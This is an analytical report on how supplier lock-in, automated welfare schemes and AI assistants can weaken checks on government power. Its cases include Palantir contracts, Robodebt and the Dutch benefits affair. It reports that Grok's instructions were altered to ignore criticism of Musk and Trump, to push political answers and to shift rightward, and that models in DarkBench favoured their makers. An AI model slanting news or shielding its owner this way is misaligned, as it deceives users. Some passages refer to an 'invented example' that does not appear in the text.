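In its records, ICE is unusually frank about how hard it would be to switch vendors. In April 2025, it added ImmigrationOS, a system to help it choose whom to arrest and track who had left the country, to an existing Palantir contract without holding a competition. The work was initially worth $30 million. OrangeSlices AI's *DHS ICE awards Immigration Lifecycle Operating System (ImmigrationOS) prototype contract to Palantir* gives ICE's reasons. Palantir had already configured its software for ICE and had a security authorisation that can take months to get, and its staff had learned how ICE works over more than a decade. ICE and Palantir have declined to say how many people the system tracks or whether it has safeguards against mistaken identity, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025).

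In June 2025, ICE gave similar reasons for keeping Palantir as the supplier of its main system for managing investigations. Biometric Update's *ICE advances sole source deal with Palantir for new surveillance backbone* reports that more than fifty companies had responded when ICE asked about alternatives. Palantir promised to finish in ten months, while ICE estimated that competitors would need 18 to 24. ICE needed the system by September 2026, so it concluded that only Palantir could deliver it in time. But ICE's delay had made Palantir harder to replace, because a competitor that started in July 2024, when ICE asked companies for information, could have taken the full 24 months and still met the deadline.

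ICE's October 2026 decision about visa vetting is a less clear case of lock-in because it involved leaving the current supplier. The Visa Security Program Tracking System holds records of officials' checks on visa applicants. ICE had forecast a competition for a five-year support contract worth $5 million to $10 million. *RFI* (2026), a request for information published that May, gave companies one week to respond.

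On 7 October, ICE published a five-page justification for cancelling its visa-vetting competition and moving the work to Foundry, Palantir's data platform. *ICE scraps visa vetting system recompete in favor of Palantir Foundry* (Kimery, 2026) first reported on the document. It contains no price, timetable or explanation of why ICE chose Palantir, according to *ICE cancels a $5 million to $10 million visa-vetting competition* (Tang, 2026). Steampunk, the current supplier, will get $1.65 million to keep the old system running for up to two years while ICE works out which contractors could carry out the move.

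Tang argues that each system ICE moves to the platform makes the next move cheaper and leaving harder. In the invented example, this would add to the cost of reconnecting linked systems. Tang also thinks the move makes engineering sense. ICE's investigations branch had spent more than $150 million on its own analytics platform, RAVEn, but an inspector general found that agents in six of the eleven field offices examined had largely stopped using it. Foundry does work, but without a price or a comparison, nobody outside ICE can check whether it was the best choice.

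Moving the records could also preserve old mistakes. In 2022, auditors found that 13 of 120 sampled visa files did not adequately support the analysts' conclusions, and that failed data transfers had left some case notes incomplete. By October 2026, ICE had completed none of the three recommended fixes, and the justification does not describe how ICE will check the records after they move.

ICE has entrenched suppliers besides Palantir. It plans to keep Parsons, which supplies a biometric system for use with foreign police, without holding a competition. According to Biometric Update's *ICE moves to keep Parsons embedded in HSI overseas biometric alert program*, ICE's justification is that replacing the company's systems would take years and millions of dollars. ICE also planned to give data analysis work to Thomson Reuters Special Services without competition, but withdrew the plan after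 other companies responded. Smith (2026) reports in *TRSS Wins $125M ICE Data Analytics BPA* that the same firm then won a five-year, $125 million agreement. The competition may still have lowered the price or improved the terms.

### The NHS break clause

England's National Health Service (NHS) gave itself more chances to leave the contract for its Federated Data Platform. The platform connects information from separate hospital systems, for example to match patients on a waiting list with free operating theatres. A consortium led by Palantir won the contract in 2023, which is worth up to £330 million over seven years. The NHS committed to only three years, from March 2024, with options to extend for two years and then for one year twice. According to *What's happening with the NHS Federated Data Platform?* (Powell, 2026), people usually call the option to stop in March 2027 the break clause.

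NHS England's *Contract explainer* lists further protections against lock-in. The NHS owns the data model it commissioned, staff can export data at any time, and patients' main records stay in separate systems. But the platform runs on Foundry, which Palantir owns. In parliamentary answers (UK Parliament, 2026), a health minister confirmed in June that the NHS could also end the contract for convenience, meaning without proving that Palantir had broken it. The minister accepted that another supplier could do the job in principle, but said that holding a competition and moving the data safely would take "planning, time, and resources".

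MPs described reliance on Palantir as "an unacceptable point of weakness", as The Next Web's *The UK is reviewing its £330M NHS deal with Palantir* reports, and two parliamentary committees recommended against extending its NHS contract. In November 2026, the government nevertheless extended the contract by two years, to March 2029. Novara Media's *UK Government to Extend Palantir’s NHS Contract by Two Years* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that a government review had found that changing suppliers within four months would be too disruptive.

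The campaign group Foxglove called this nonsense, because the contract requires Palantir to provide up to 24 months of support after it ends. Foxglove is right that hospitals would not have lost the service overnight. But the government had no replacement ready and had not begun looking for one, which strengthened Palantir's position more than anything in the contract did. The government would have had to choose a supplier and move the data during those 24 months.

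The new timetable leaves little room for delay. *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now* (Stan, 2026) reports that health minister James Frith told MPs a competition for the next contract would begin in the second half of 2027 and take 18 months. If it begins after September 2027, it will finish after the current contract expires, and the winner will then still have to move the data. Ministers might use Palantir's support period or another one-year extension to cover the gap. Good Law Project celebrates the decision in *WIN* (2026) as the end of Palantir's contract, but Frith did not say whether Palantir could bid for the next one.

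By June 2026, 168 NHS trusts, which run hospitals and other services, had signed up to the platform. Leaving is probably easier than that number suggests. Novara Media reports that dozens of hospitals supposedly benefiting from the platform were not using it, and a hospital that never adopted the software has little to move. Those hospitals could also become dependent during the two-year extension, unless the NHS limits new uses while it looks for a replacement.

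### Switzerland's refusals

Swiss authorities avoided these problems by not buying Palantir's software. The magazine Republik reported in December 2025 that Palantir had spent about seven years approaching Swiss federal bodies and that they had turned it down at least nine times. An internal army assessment warned that the US government might get access to Swiss data and that the army would depend on Palantir's specialists. It recommended looking at alternatives.

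Refusing at that stage was much easier for the Swiss than leaving would be for the NHS, because they had no data to move out of Palantir's software and no staff to retrain. They did give up any benefits the software might have brought. Switzerland could still become dependent on another supplier, so its refusals are stronger evidence that governments can turn down a vendor than that they can avoid lock-in.

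### Who gains from dependence

Dependence on a supplier can give the supplier leverage over the state. A company that an agency can't replace may raise its price, resist an audit or refuse work it dislikes. Novara Media reports that Palantir sent intimidating letters to MPs who had criticised it in Parliament. The letters suggest Palantir was willing to pressure its critics, but it could have sent them even if the government didn't depend on it.

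An executive can also gain power through a supplier that does whatever the executive asks. ICE's records fit this description better. They contain no evidence that Palantir has forced a policy on the agency or refused a request. Palantir gets more work, and ICE gets tools faster than it could by holding an open competition or building them itself. Courts and legislatures lose influence if a company's software hides the details of how officials use those tools. Cancelling competitions also gives outsiders fewer chances to learn what the government is buying.

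Some failures only waste money. RAVEn cost more than $150 million, but nobody gained control of ICE through it. An overpriced contract threatens checks on power only if it gives somebody influence they would not otherwise have, for example by letting the supplier demand a change in the law or by letting the government act without officials who might have refused.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

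Anthropic tried to use its leverage as a supplier to restrain the US executive branch. In July 2025, the Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic later sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label intended for suppliers that could endanger government systems.

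The Pentagon found it difficult to replace Claude at first. When President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products in February 2026, he gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. The Wall Street Journal reported that US forces used Claude in strikes on Iran within hours of the order. But OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified networks almost immediately. Anthropic could inconvenience the military but not deprive it of advanced AI, because other companies were ready to sell it.

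Courts have disagreed about the government's response. In August 2026, a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation under a different law by two votes to one. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) explains that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

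The government has a reasonable concern. A general can't rely on software its maker might alter or withdraw during a war, and most people would rather have elected officials than a company decide how the military operates. But every AI developer can influence its own models, so if courts apply the majority's reasoning widely, the government could threaten any supplier that tries to set limits. Other suppliers will have noticed what happened to Anthropic. So far, the dispute suggests that a government with several suppliers has more power over each supplier than that supplier has over the government.

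### What has worked against lock-in

Governments have tried several remedies, with mixed results:

| Remedy | Where governments tried it | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Open formats or easy data export | NHS platform, ICE's investigations system | The NHS extended its contract, and ICE still found only Palantir suitable |
| A fixed date for leaving | NHS platform | A public review, a two-year extension and a new end date |
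| Competition after a no-bid plan | ICE data analysis | The same supplier won |
| Building software in-house | ICE's RAVEn platform | Many agents stopped using it |
| Refusing to buy | Switzerland | No dependence on Palantir |

Open formats reduce only part of the cost of changing suppliers. ICE plans to store and search its investigation data with Apache Iceberg and Trino, open-source tools that any supplier can use. In the invented example, such tools might cut the cost of converting data from £6 million to £1 million. The total would still be £25 million, because the ministry would have to retrain staff, reconnect systems and run two sets of software for a while.

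Governments can leave a supplier if they prepare to. In October 2025, the German state of Schleswig-Holstein announced that it had finished moving more than 40,000 mailboxes from Microsoft's email software to open-source alternatives. Email is easier to replace than a platform that combines hospital or police data, because many email products use the same standards. But Schleswig-Holstein had also planned the change for years, whereas British ministers had not chosen a replacement for Palantir when their decision was due.

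British ministers didn't use the break clause, but it forced them to review the contract and explain their decision, and Frith told MPs that the NHS "should avoid being locked into any single technology". Such a clause would be more effective if the government had to test its exit plan well before the deadline. NHS England already tests every year whether the platform can recover from an outage. It could also move one hospital's data and applications to another supplier's system and record the cost and time. Ministers would then know whether four months was too short, and rivals would have a working example to improve on.

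Using several suppliers is the remedy that most clearly strengthens a government's bargaining power, but the Pentagon case shows that it also lets the government replace a company that refuses to help with surveillance. Legislatures could reduce this problem by writing limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons into law, since the limits would apply whichever company won the contract.

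## Official inquiries into decisions handed to automated systems

Governments use automated systems to make judgments and carry out tasks that officials once handled. This delegation can weaken checks on power even when its only aim is to save money. The best evidence comes from inquiries into two welfare scandals, Australia's Robodebt scheme and the Dutch childcare benefits affair. Both inquiries could compel ministers and officials to testify, so the public knows a good deal about who had doubts and when.

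### How Robodebt calculated debts

Australian benefits depend on a person's earnings each fortnight, but employers often reported only annual pay to the tax office. From July 2015, the Department of Human Services spread that total evenly across the fortnights, a method called income averaging, and treated any excess over what the person had reported as a sign of overpayment.

Suppose a benefit pays A$500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100. Someone earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then loses the job and spends the next 13 on the benefit, earning nothing. The employer reports A$26,000 for the year, so the system assumes the person earned A$1,000 in every fortnight.

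| While on benefits | What happened | What the system assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings per fortnight | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due per fortnight | A$500 | A$50 |
| Benefit paid per fortnight | A$500 | A$500 |
| Overpayment over 13 fortnights | None | A$5,850 |

The scheme could also add a 10 percent penalty, which would bring the demand to A$6,435 for someone who owed nothing.

Averaging works for people with steady earnings, which many people on benefits don't have. The Conversation's *Why robodebt’s use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* points out that averaging suits students especially badly, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide. The department had reason to know this. Its own analysis in 2014 found that just over 95 percent of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amount staff worked out by hand, according to the Attorney-General’s Department's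 *Summary of the report*.

The government eventually refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts worth A$1.751 billion, according to the official overview reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023). Counts of everyone affected vary. *Accountability and justice*, which called for a Royal Commission, estimates that the scheme raised illegitimate debts against 433,000 people, while the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* refers to more than 500,000 victims. The scheme also lost money, costing the government A$971 million and saving it about A$406 million, compared with the A$4.8 billion in savings it had budgeted for.

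### Five years of legal warnings

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, found that lawyers had questioned income averaging before the scheme began and kept doing so until it ended.

| When | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | In-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging might not fit the law | The proposal to Cabinet left out averaging and said no new law was needed |
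| March 2017 | A tribunal member ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt | The Department of Human Services neither appealed nor changed the scheme |
| August 2018 | An outside law firm advised that the law did not permit it | Officials paid for the draft advice but never had it finalised |
| March 2019 | Government lawyers advised that a woman suing over her debt had good prospects | The department recalculated her debt as nil, hoping to end the case |
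| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, agreed that averaging alone could not prove a debt | The government stopped relying on it in November |

In early 2017, amid many newspaper stories about false debts, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, began an inquiry. Social Services officials first withheld the 2014 advice from him, then handed it over with a false explanation of why it no longer applied. He decided not to question the scheme's legality in his report, and ministers cited the report for years as proof that the scheme was lawful.

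A second woman, Deanna Amato, sued in June 2019. The government settled her case that November, and the Federal Court declared that averaged income data could not establish a debt. The original aim of automating debt collection was to save money, and nobody seems to have done it to escape the courts or the Ombudsman. Once the scheme was running, officials had careers and budgets to protect, and some deliberately hid its legal weakness.

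### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax office pays much of the cost of childcare for working parents. Between 2004 and 2019, it wrongly accused tens of thousands of them of fraud, according to DutchNews' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024). A family could have to repay everything it had received because of a small mistake. For example, if a parent received €10,000 but couldn't prove they had paid the last €500 of their own share, the office might demand the whole €10,000 back.

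According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the office chose whom to check using a statistical model, which from 2013 gave each application a risk score between 0 and 1. The model was trained on past applications to identify features associated with errors, and one of its inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. An official then examined the highest-scoring applications but could not see why they had scored so high. DutchNews reports that the office also treated dual nationality as a risk factor. Parents with foreign backgrounds were therefore more likely to be investigated, and parents with little money were least able to cope. The authorities took more than 1,600 children of affected parents into care, although this doesn't show that the debts caused the removals.

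Courts could have stopped the harshest demands, but until October 2019 the country's highest administrative court accepted the tax office's view that the law required full repayment. Parliament was slow to react partly because it had helped to cause the problem. The Dutch House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and law", 2024) finds that MPs passed poor laws, failed to fix them and joined journalists in demanding a tougher approach to fraud. Officials also ignored a 2017 memo in which Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax office, advised that the office had treated one group of parents wrongly and should compensate them. Parliament did not see the memo until 2020.

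The Dutch House of Representatives' *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of the first parliamentary inquiry, came out that December, and the cabinet resigned a month later. Prime Minister Mark Rutte stayed in office after his party won the March 2021 election. Palmen later became the minister responsible for compensating the parents, some of whom were still waiting in 2024, as DutchNews' *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024) reports. The second inquiry warned that a similar scandal "could happen again tomorrow" and blamed all three branches of government.

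### Why complaints and appeals achieved so little

People in both countries could challenge a decision, but the schemes made them prove their innocence. Before Robodebt, an Australian compliance officer who noticed a discrepancy would check the file, contact the person and, if necessary, require the employer to supply pay records. Under Robodebt, the person had to find those records, sometimes for jobs they had left five years earlier. The department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months. In a 2015 pilot, about 60 percent of people did not respond, and the full scheme used average income when someone did not respond.

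Officials also knew less about each case and could do less about it. Robodebt's designers left the compliance team's phone number off the first letters so that people would have to use the website. The debt notices did not explain how the debt had been calculated, and compliance staff struggled with the system too. Staff who understood the problem had little influence. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, raised her concerns with her managers in 2016 and wrote to the head of the department in January 2017. Holmes found that the head had failed to engage with her concerns.

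Responsibility was split so widely that almost everyone could rely on someone else. Social Services was in charge of the law, Human Services ran the scheme, and the tax office supplied the data. The government argued to the Commission that the tax office did not have to know exactly what Human Services did with that data, but Holmes doubted this. Cabinet trusted a form saying that no legislation was needed. The Ombudsman trusted a letter from the head of Social Services, who had not checked whether his department held contrary advice, and ministers then trusted the Ombudsman. The Dutch branches of government similarly relied on one another. Judges applied the law as they thought parliament had written it, while MPs could assume that judges would protect anyone the law treated unfairly.

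Individual complaints revealed little about the wider pattern of errors. Australian tribunal members set aside a number of Robodebt debts, but the tribunal did not publish first-level decisions, so people with the same problem did not know that others had won, and even tribunal members might not know how their colleagues had ruled. The department could correct one person's debt and keep averaging everyone else's income. When the Dutch national ombudsman criticised the tax office in 2017, his report dealt with a few hundred parents who had used one childminding agency. The scale of the scandal took two more years to become clear.

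Some of this harm would have occurred without computers. Dutch law and the courts' reading of it made repayments ruinous, and human officials enforced them. Automation mainly increased the number of people affected. Australian compliance staff had reviewed about 20,000 files a year, but by late 2016 Robodebt was sending 20,000 letters a week.

### What governments now delegate to AI

Since 2025, governments have begun to give AI a wider range of tasks, including some that require reading and writing.

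- **Drafting rules.** In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that the United Arab Emirates planned to use AI to help write laws and suggest changes to existing ones. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the US Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini, and that its top lawyer had told staff the rules only had to be "good enough".
- **Triaging cases.** The Guardian reported in January 2025 that Britain's welfare department was using AI to read the thousands of letters it gets each day and pick out people who need help urgently. In January 2026, the US Medicare programme began a trial in six states in which companies use AI to help decide whether certain treatments need closer review before Medicare pays for them.
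- **Advising officials.** In 2025, the British Home Office published results from a test of language models that summarised asylum interviews and searched policy documents for caseworkers. The summaries saved an average of 23 minutes per case, but 9 percent were inaccurate or lacked references to the transcript.

Some of these uses could make government fairer. A person in crisis benefits if software finds their letter on the first day instead of the thirtieth. But the Medicare trial, like both scandals, involves a financial incentive to withhold or recover money. The companies earn a share of the spending they prevent, although a human clinician has to approve each refusal. Australia paid private debt collectors on commission, and the second Dutch inquiry found that counting on recovered money encouraged officials to look for fraud where none existed.

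Language models can also introduce errors into the advice that governments use to oversee automation. In 2025, the consultancy Deloitte partly refunded the Australian government for a review of the country's automated system of welfare penalties. Deloitte had used a language model for part of the work, and the review cited publications that don't exist and included an invented quotation from the ruling in Amato's case. A university researcher noticed the errors after the government published the review.

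### How often officials overrule automated advice

Governments usually answer such concerns by saying that a human makes the final decision. That protects people only if the human sometimes overrules the software for good reasons, and in some systems officials rarely do. Polish job centres used a questionnaire and a formula to sort unemployed people into three categories, and staff changed the result in 0.58 percent of cases, according to the Panoptykon Foundation's *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2015). A 2022 audit by the Eticas Foundation found that Spanish police kept the computer's rating of the risk to domestic violence victims in about 95 percent of cases.

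Officials should rarely overrule good advice, so a low rate of disagreement doesn't prove that they trust the advice blindly. The rate has to be compared with how often the advice is wrong. If the Polish formula put 5 percent of people in the wrong category, staff overruled it too rarely to have corrected more than about an eighth of the errors.

Experimental evidence is more mixed. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. In one experiment with members of the public, people followed advice more readily when it matched ethnic stereotypes. The civil servants did not show this bias, possibly because the childcare benefits scandal had just made them more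 aware of such bias.

The most encouraging evidence comes from a child protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a technical fault produced some wrong risk scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova found that staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though they did not know about the fault and sometimes needed a supervisor's approval to override it. However, the staff had talked to the caller and could look up the family's records, whereas the Dutch officials could see that the model had marked a file as risky but not why.

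All of these studies examined scores or categories, not written advice from a language model. Written reasons could make errors easier to find, because an official can check each claim against the file, but they could also make a bad recommendation more persuasive, particularly to an official with many more cases to finish that day.

### Whether the checks worked in the end

Both schemes ended in exposure, refunds and official inquiries. Robodebt's victims won a class action settlement in 2020, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay them another A$475 million. These cases show how delegating decisions to automated systems can disable checks, but they don't show anyone using that delegation to concentrate power. Neither government used its scheme to stay in power or to punish opponents, and Robodebt became a political embarrassment.

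The inquiries also show how slowly checks can work in established democracies. Australia and the Netherlands have independent courts, competitive elections and a free press, but Robodebt ran for more than four years after lawyers first questioned it, and the Dutch scheme ran for about fifteen years. Refunds could not repair all the harm. Two mothers told the Royal Commission that their sons had died by suicide after being pursued for debts under the scheme, and Holmes was confident that there had been other such deaths. A government that wanted to use a similar system against its critics would have had several years to do so, and more reason to resist the courts than ministers who only wanted savings.

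Another objection is that both schemes used crude technology, which is true of Robodebt, though the Dutch model learned from data. Capable AI might have avoided Robodebt's central mistake by reading payslips, asking employers for employment dates and identifying people who had worked for only half the year. It could also help claimants write appeals, or help an ombudsman find the same error in thousands of complaints.

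But Robodebt's simplicity also made it easier to challenge. Dividing a year's pay by 26 obviously gives the wrong fortnightly income for somebody who worked only six months, yet it still took almost three years after the public outcry to stop the scheme. If a model weighed hundreds of facts about each person, a claimant's lawyer would find it much harder to show what had gone wrong. Holmes warned that more sophisticated AI could make failures even more disastrous, because governments can deploy it so quickly and widely.

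Holmes recommended that agencies tell people when they automate decisions, publish the rules and algorithms for experts to examine, and give people a clear way to seek review. She also proposed creating a body to audit automated decisions and publishing first-level tribunal rulings on important points of law. In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, Carney, the tribunal member who ruled against averaging in March 2017, thinks that reforms since the royal commission protect individual rights better but do little about the structural causes. Holmes wrote that preventing another Robodebt would depend on the will of the government of the day.

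### Officials who can refuse

Officials who can refuse an order limit what a government can do, whatever the courts decide later. In 1972, President Nixon's staff gave Johnnie Walters, the head of the US tax service, a list of hundreds of political opponents to investigate. Walters refused, with the treasury secretary's support, and locked the list in his safe. The following year, he gave it to a congressional committee. No judge had to rule on the request, and the people on the list did not have to prove anything.

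Most officials are less brave than Walters or have less support, and many Australian officials went along with Robodebt. But a policy that needs many people is more likely to involve somebody who will expose it. If each official had an independent 1 percent chance of going public about an unlawful order, a scheme that needed 1,000 officials would almost certainly leak, while one that needed ten would have about a 10 percent chance of leaking. These figures are only illustrative, because real officials influence one another, but automation reduces the number of people who have to agree.

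Officials slow a government down even when they obey it. Australian compliance staff would have needed 43 years to review 860,000 discrepancies at the old rate of 20,000 a year. They would also have spoken to many of the people involved, and might have learned that the debts were false before the government demanded payment.

Officials can also use this check to obstruct lawful policies that voters chose, so governments have a legitimate reason to want reliable administration. Some AI systems can decline improper requests too. But a thousand officials can reach different conclusions, and at least a few may speak out. If copies of one model do their work, whoever controls its instructions may be able to remove every objection with a single change.

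## Surveys and audits of AI assistants as a source of news

Citizens who get their facts from an AI assistant depend on whoever controls its instructions. AI assistants are conversational products, such as ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, that answer questions and do tasks for the public. If one of them became most people's main source of news, its owner, or a government that could pressure the owner, could change what millions of people learn about their rulers without closing any newspapers. Surveys suggest that AI assistants are still a long way from being most people's main source of news.

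### How many people get news from assistants

The Reuters Institute at Oxford surveys about 2,000 people in each of 48 countries and territories every year. According to its *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026), 10 percent of respondents had used a chatbot for news in the past week, up from 7 percent in 2025. Its *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that only 1 percent call AI their main source of news.

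Surveys that ask whether people ever use assistants produce much higher figures. For *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) asked 5,119 US adults in February 2026, "Do you ever use an artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot like ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot?" Forty-nine percent said yes, and the survey then asked those users whether they ever used chatbots "to get news". An earlier Pew Research Center survey, reported in *Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT*, asked how often people did so. The British regulator Ofcom asked about use in the past month, as Ponsford (2026) reports in *One in five Britons now using AI to access news*.

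| Survey | What it measured | Share of all adults |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters Institute, 48 markets, 2026 | Used a chatbot for news in the past week | 10% |
| Reuters Institute, 48 markets, 2026 | AI is the main source of news | 1% |
| Gottfried and colleagues, US, February 2026 | Ever use a chatbot for anything | 49% |
| Gottfried and colleagues, US, February 2026 | Ever use a chatbot to get news | 13% |
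| Pew Research Center, US, August 2025 | Get news from chatbots often, sometimes or rarely | 2%, 7% and 16% |
| Ofcom, UK, 2026 | Got news through an AI app or service in the past month | 21% |

Estimates of how many people get news from chatbots depend heavily on how the question is worded. In August 2025, a quarter of Americans said they got news from chatbots at least rarely, but six months later only 13 percent said they ever did. Chatbots were becoming more popular over that period, so the figure probably fell because people who would choose "rarely" from a list answer no to a yes-or-no question. The Reuters Institute puts weekly use in Britain at 4 percent, the lowest of any country it surveyed. Ofcom's figure is five times as high, probably because it covers a longer period and possibly because it counts more kinds of AI service.

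Weekly use of chatbots for news doubled in Greece, to 12 percent, and in South Korea, to 14 percent, but didn't rise in the United States, Britain, France or Germany. Among the youngest adults, 17 percent use chatbots for news each week, compared with 5 percent of the oldest. Mediaite's *Overhyped?* reports a Pew poll in which 1 percent of Americans turned first to an AI assistant when news broke, while 36 percent went to their preferred news organisation.

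These figures mostly leave out the AI summaries that search engines place above their results. Sixty percent of Americans say they read these summaries, according to Gottfried and colleagues, and people can see them without choosing to use an assistant. Google mostly withholds them from searches about breaking news but shows them for background questions, such as how a war began.

Visits from Google search to more than 2,500 news sites fell by a third between November 2024 and November 2025, and by 38 percent in the United States, according to the analytics company Chartbeat. The figures don't show how much of the fall AI summaries caused. If the trend continues, publishers may have less money to pay reporters, which could weaken an informational check even if every AI answer is accurate. An assistant can summarise Direkt36's interview with the Hungarian detective, for example, but reporters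 had to persuade him to talk first.

### How concentrated the market is

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl index, which squares each company's percentage share of a market and adds up the results. Ten newspapers with 10 percent each score 10 × 10², or 1,000. Three assistants with 60, 25 and 15 percent score 3,600 + 625 + 225, or 4,450. A monopoly scores 10,000. US competition authorities call a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800.

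Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026) estimates how web visits were divided among seven large assistants. In October 2026, ChatGPT had 56.6 percent, Gemini 24.7 percent, Anthropic's Claude 11.7 percent and the other four about 7 percent combined. Those shares give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a measure of market concentration, of about 3,970. EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) reports a higher estimate for ChatGPT, of more than 81 percent, based on sessions in mobile apps as well as on websites.

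| What the shares measure | Date | Herfindahl index |
|---|---|---|
| Web visits, worldwide | October 2025 | 5,580 |
| Web visits, worldwide | October 2026 | 3,970 |
| Web visits, United States | October 2026 | 4,460 |
| Web visits, United Kingdom | September 2026 | 5,030 |
| Web and app sessions, worldwide | September 2026 | Above 6,500 |

The market for AI assistants is highly concentrated on every measure. Web visits have become less concentrated over the past year, but ChatGPT still dominates once apps are included. These shares cover all uses of assistants, so the market for news could look different. They also leave out Meta AI and the largest Chinese assistants.

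People can hear from many sources even when the score is high. One assistant can draw on hundreds of newspapers, and someone who uses ChatGPT may also watch the BBC. Different assistants also rely on different material. PPC Land (2026) reports research by the analytics company Similarweb in which only 11 percent of citations overlapped between major AI platforms. But a single company still decides how each assistant selects and summarises its sources, and users often can't see which ones it used. Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026* (2026) estimates that about 6.8 percent of US prompts to ChatGPT in May 2026 produced an answer with a citation, though most of those prompts were probably not about news.

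The index can also make a market look safer than it is. A market split equally among ten assistants would score only 1,000, even if one government dictated what all ten could say about that government.

### How accurate the answers are

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) coordinated the largest audit of assistants' news answers, and the BBC led it. EBU's *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025) reports that journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45 percent of answers. Thirty-one percent had serious sourcing problems, such as a missing or misleading attribution, and 20 percent had major inaccuracies, including invented details and outdated information.

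Gemini did much worse than the others, with significant problems in 76 percent of its answers, mainly because of poor sourcing. If each assistant supplied a quarter of the answers, the other three averaged about 35 percent. The assessors work for broadcasters that compete with assistants for an audience. They did not apply the same test to newspaper articles or search results, so the study shows that assistants made many mistakes, but not whether people would have been better informed without them.

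The companies have replaced their models several times since then, but the EBU was still citing the 2025 results in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). Newer audits suggest that some problems remain. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact tested five leading models for ten weeks and found persistent errors about civic facts that change over time, according to Disrupts' *AI chatbots fail civic fact tests, Full Fact benchmark finds* (2026). Such errors matter most near an election, when a voter may ask about a deadline that has just changed. Jordaan's *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (2026) describes audits in which chatbots got the facts right but failed on context and judgement. Such failures can make a conspiracy theory seem more respectable.

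### Political slant and answers about the makers

Unlike random errors, a consistent slant in AI answers could favour a particular person or group. In 2025, the political scientists Westwood, Grimmer and Hall asked about 10,000 Americans to judge answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, both Democrats and Republicans thought nearly all the models leaned left. Respondents saw the strongest slant in OpenAI's models. They saw less slant when the researchers instructed models to be neutral.

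OpenAI reported less bias in October 2025, estimating that fewer than 0.01 percent of ChatGPT's answers showed any political bias. The two findings are compatible because most conversations with ChatGPT have nothing to do with politics. An accurate answer can favour one party, so perceived slant does not prove that an answer is wrong. But the effect of the neutrality instruction matters for checks on power, because whoever writes an assistant's instructions could also use them to increase its slant.

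Researchers have paid less attention to how assistants answer questions about their own makers. *DarkBench*, a 2025 set of tests for manipulative behaviour in chatbots, included prompts that invited a model to compare its developer's products with rivals', and some models favoured their developers. Few studies have systematically tested the more serious possibility that an assistant would play down a scandal involving its owner. The best evidence comes from Grok, which is made by Elon Musk's company xAI and also answers users publicly on Musk's social network X.

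### The changes to Grok

In 2025, changes to Grok's instructions affected its political answers at least three times.

| Month | What changed | How people noticed | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | An instruction told Grok to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation | Users saw it in the reasoning that Grok displays | xAI removed it soon after users pointed it out |
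| May | An instruction told Grok to give a particular answer on a political topic | Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about unrelated subjects | Less than a day |
| July | New instructions encouraged Grok to be blunt and not to worry about offending people | Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks | About 16 hours, according to xAI |

xAI blamed an employee for the February change and an "unauthorized modification" for the one in May. Musk had himself promoted the claim about South Africa, but nobody has shown that he ordered either change. After the May incident, xAI began publishing Grok's instructions and promised to monitor its answers around the clock.

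People caught these changes quickly because the results were absurd or because Grok displayed the instruction. A subtler change would be harder to spot. In July 2025, Musk publicly apologised for a Grok answer that gave misinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilisation, and promised to fix the answer. The next day, Grok's answer was low birth rates. The New York Times put the same political questions to different versions of Grok and found that, by 11 July, xAI's changes had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions. xAI didn't treat this shift as a fault to be reversed.

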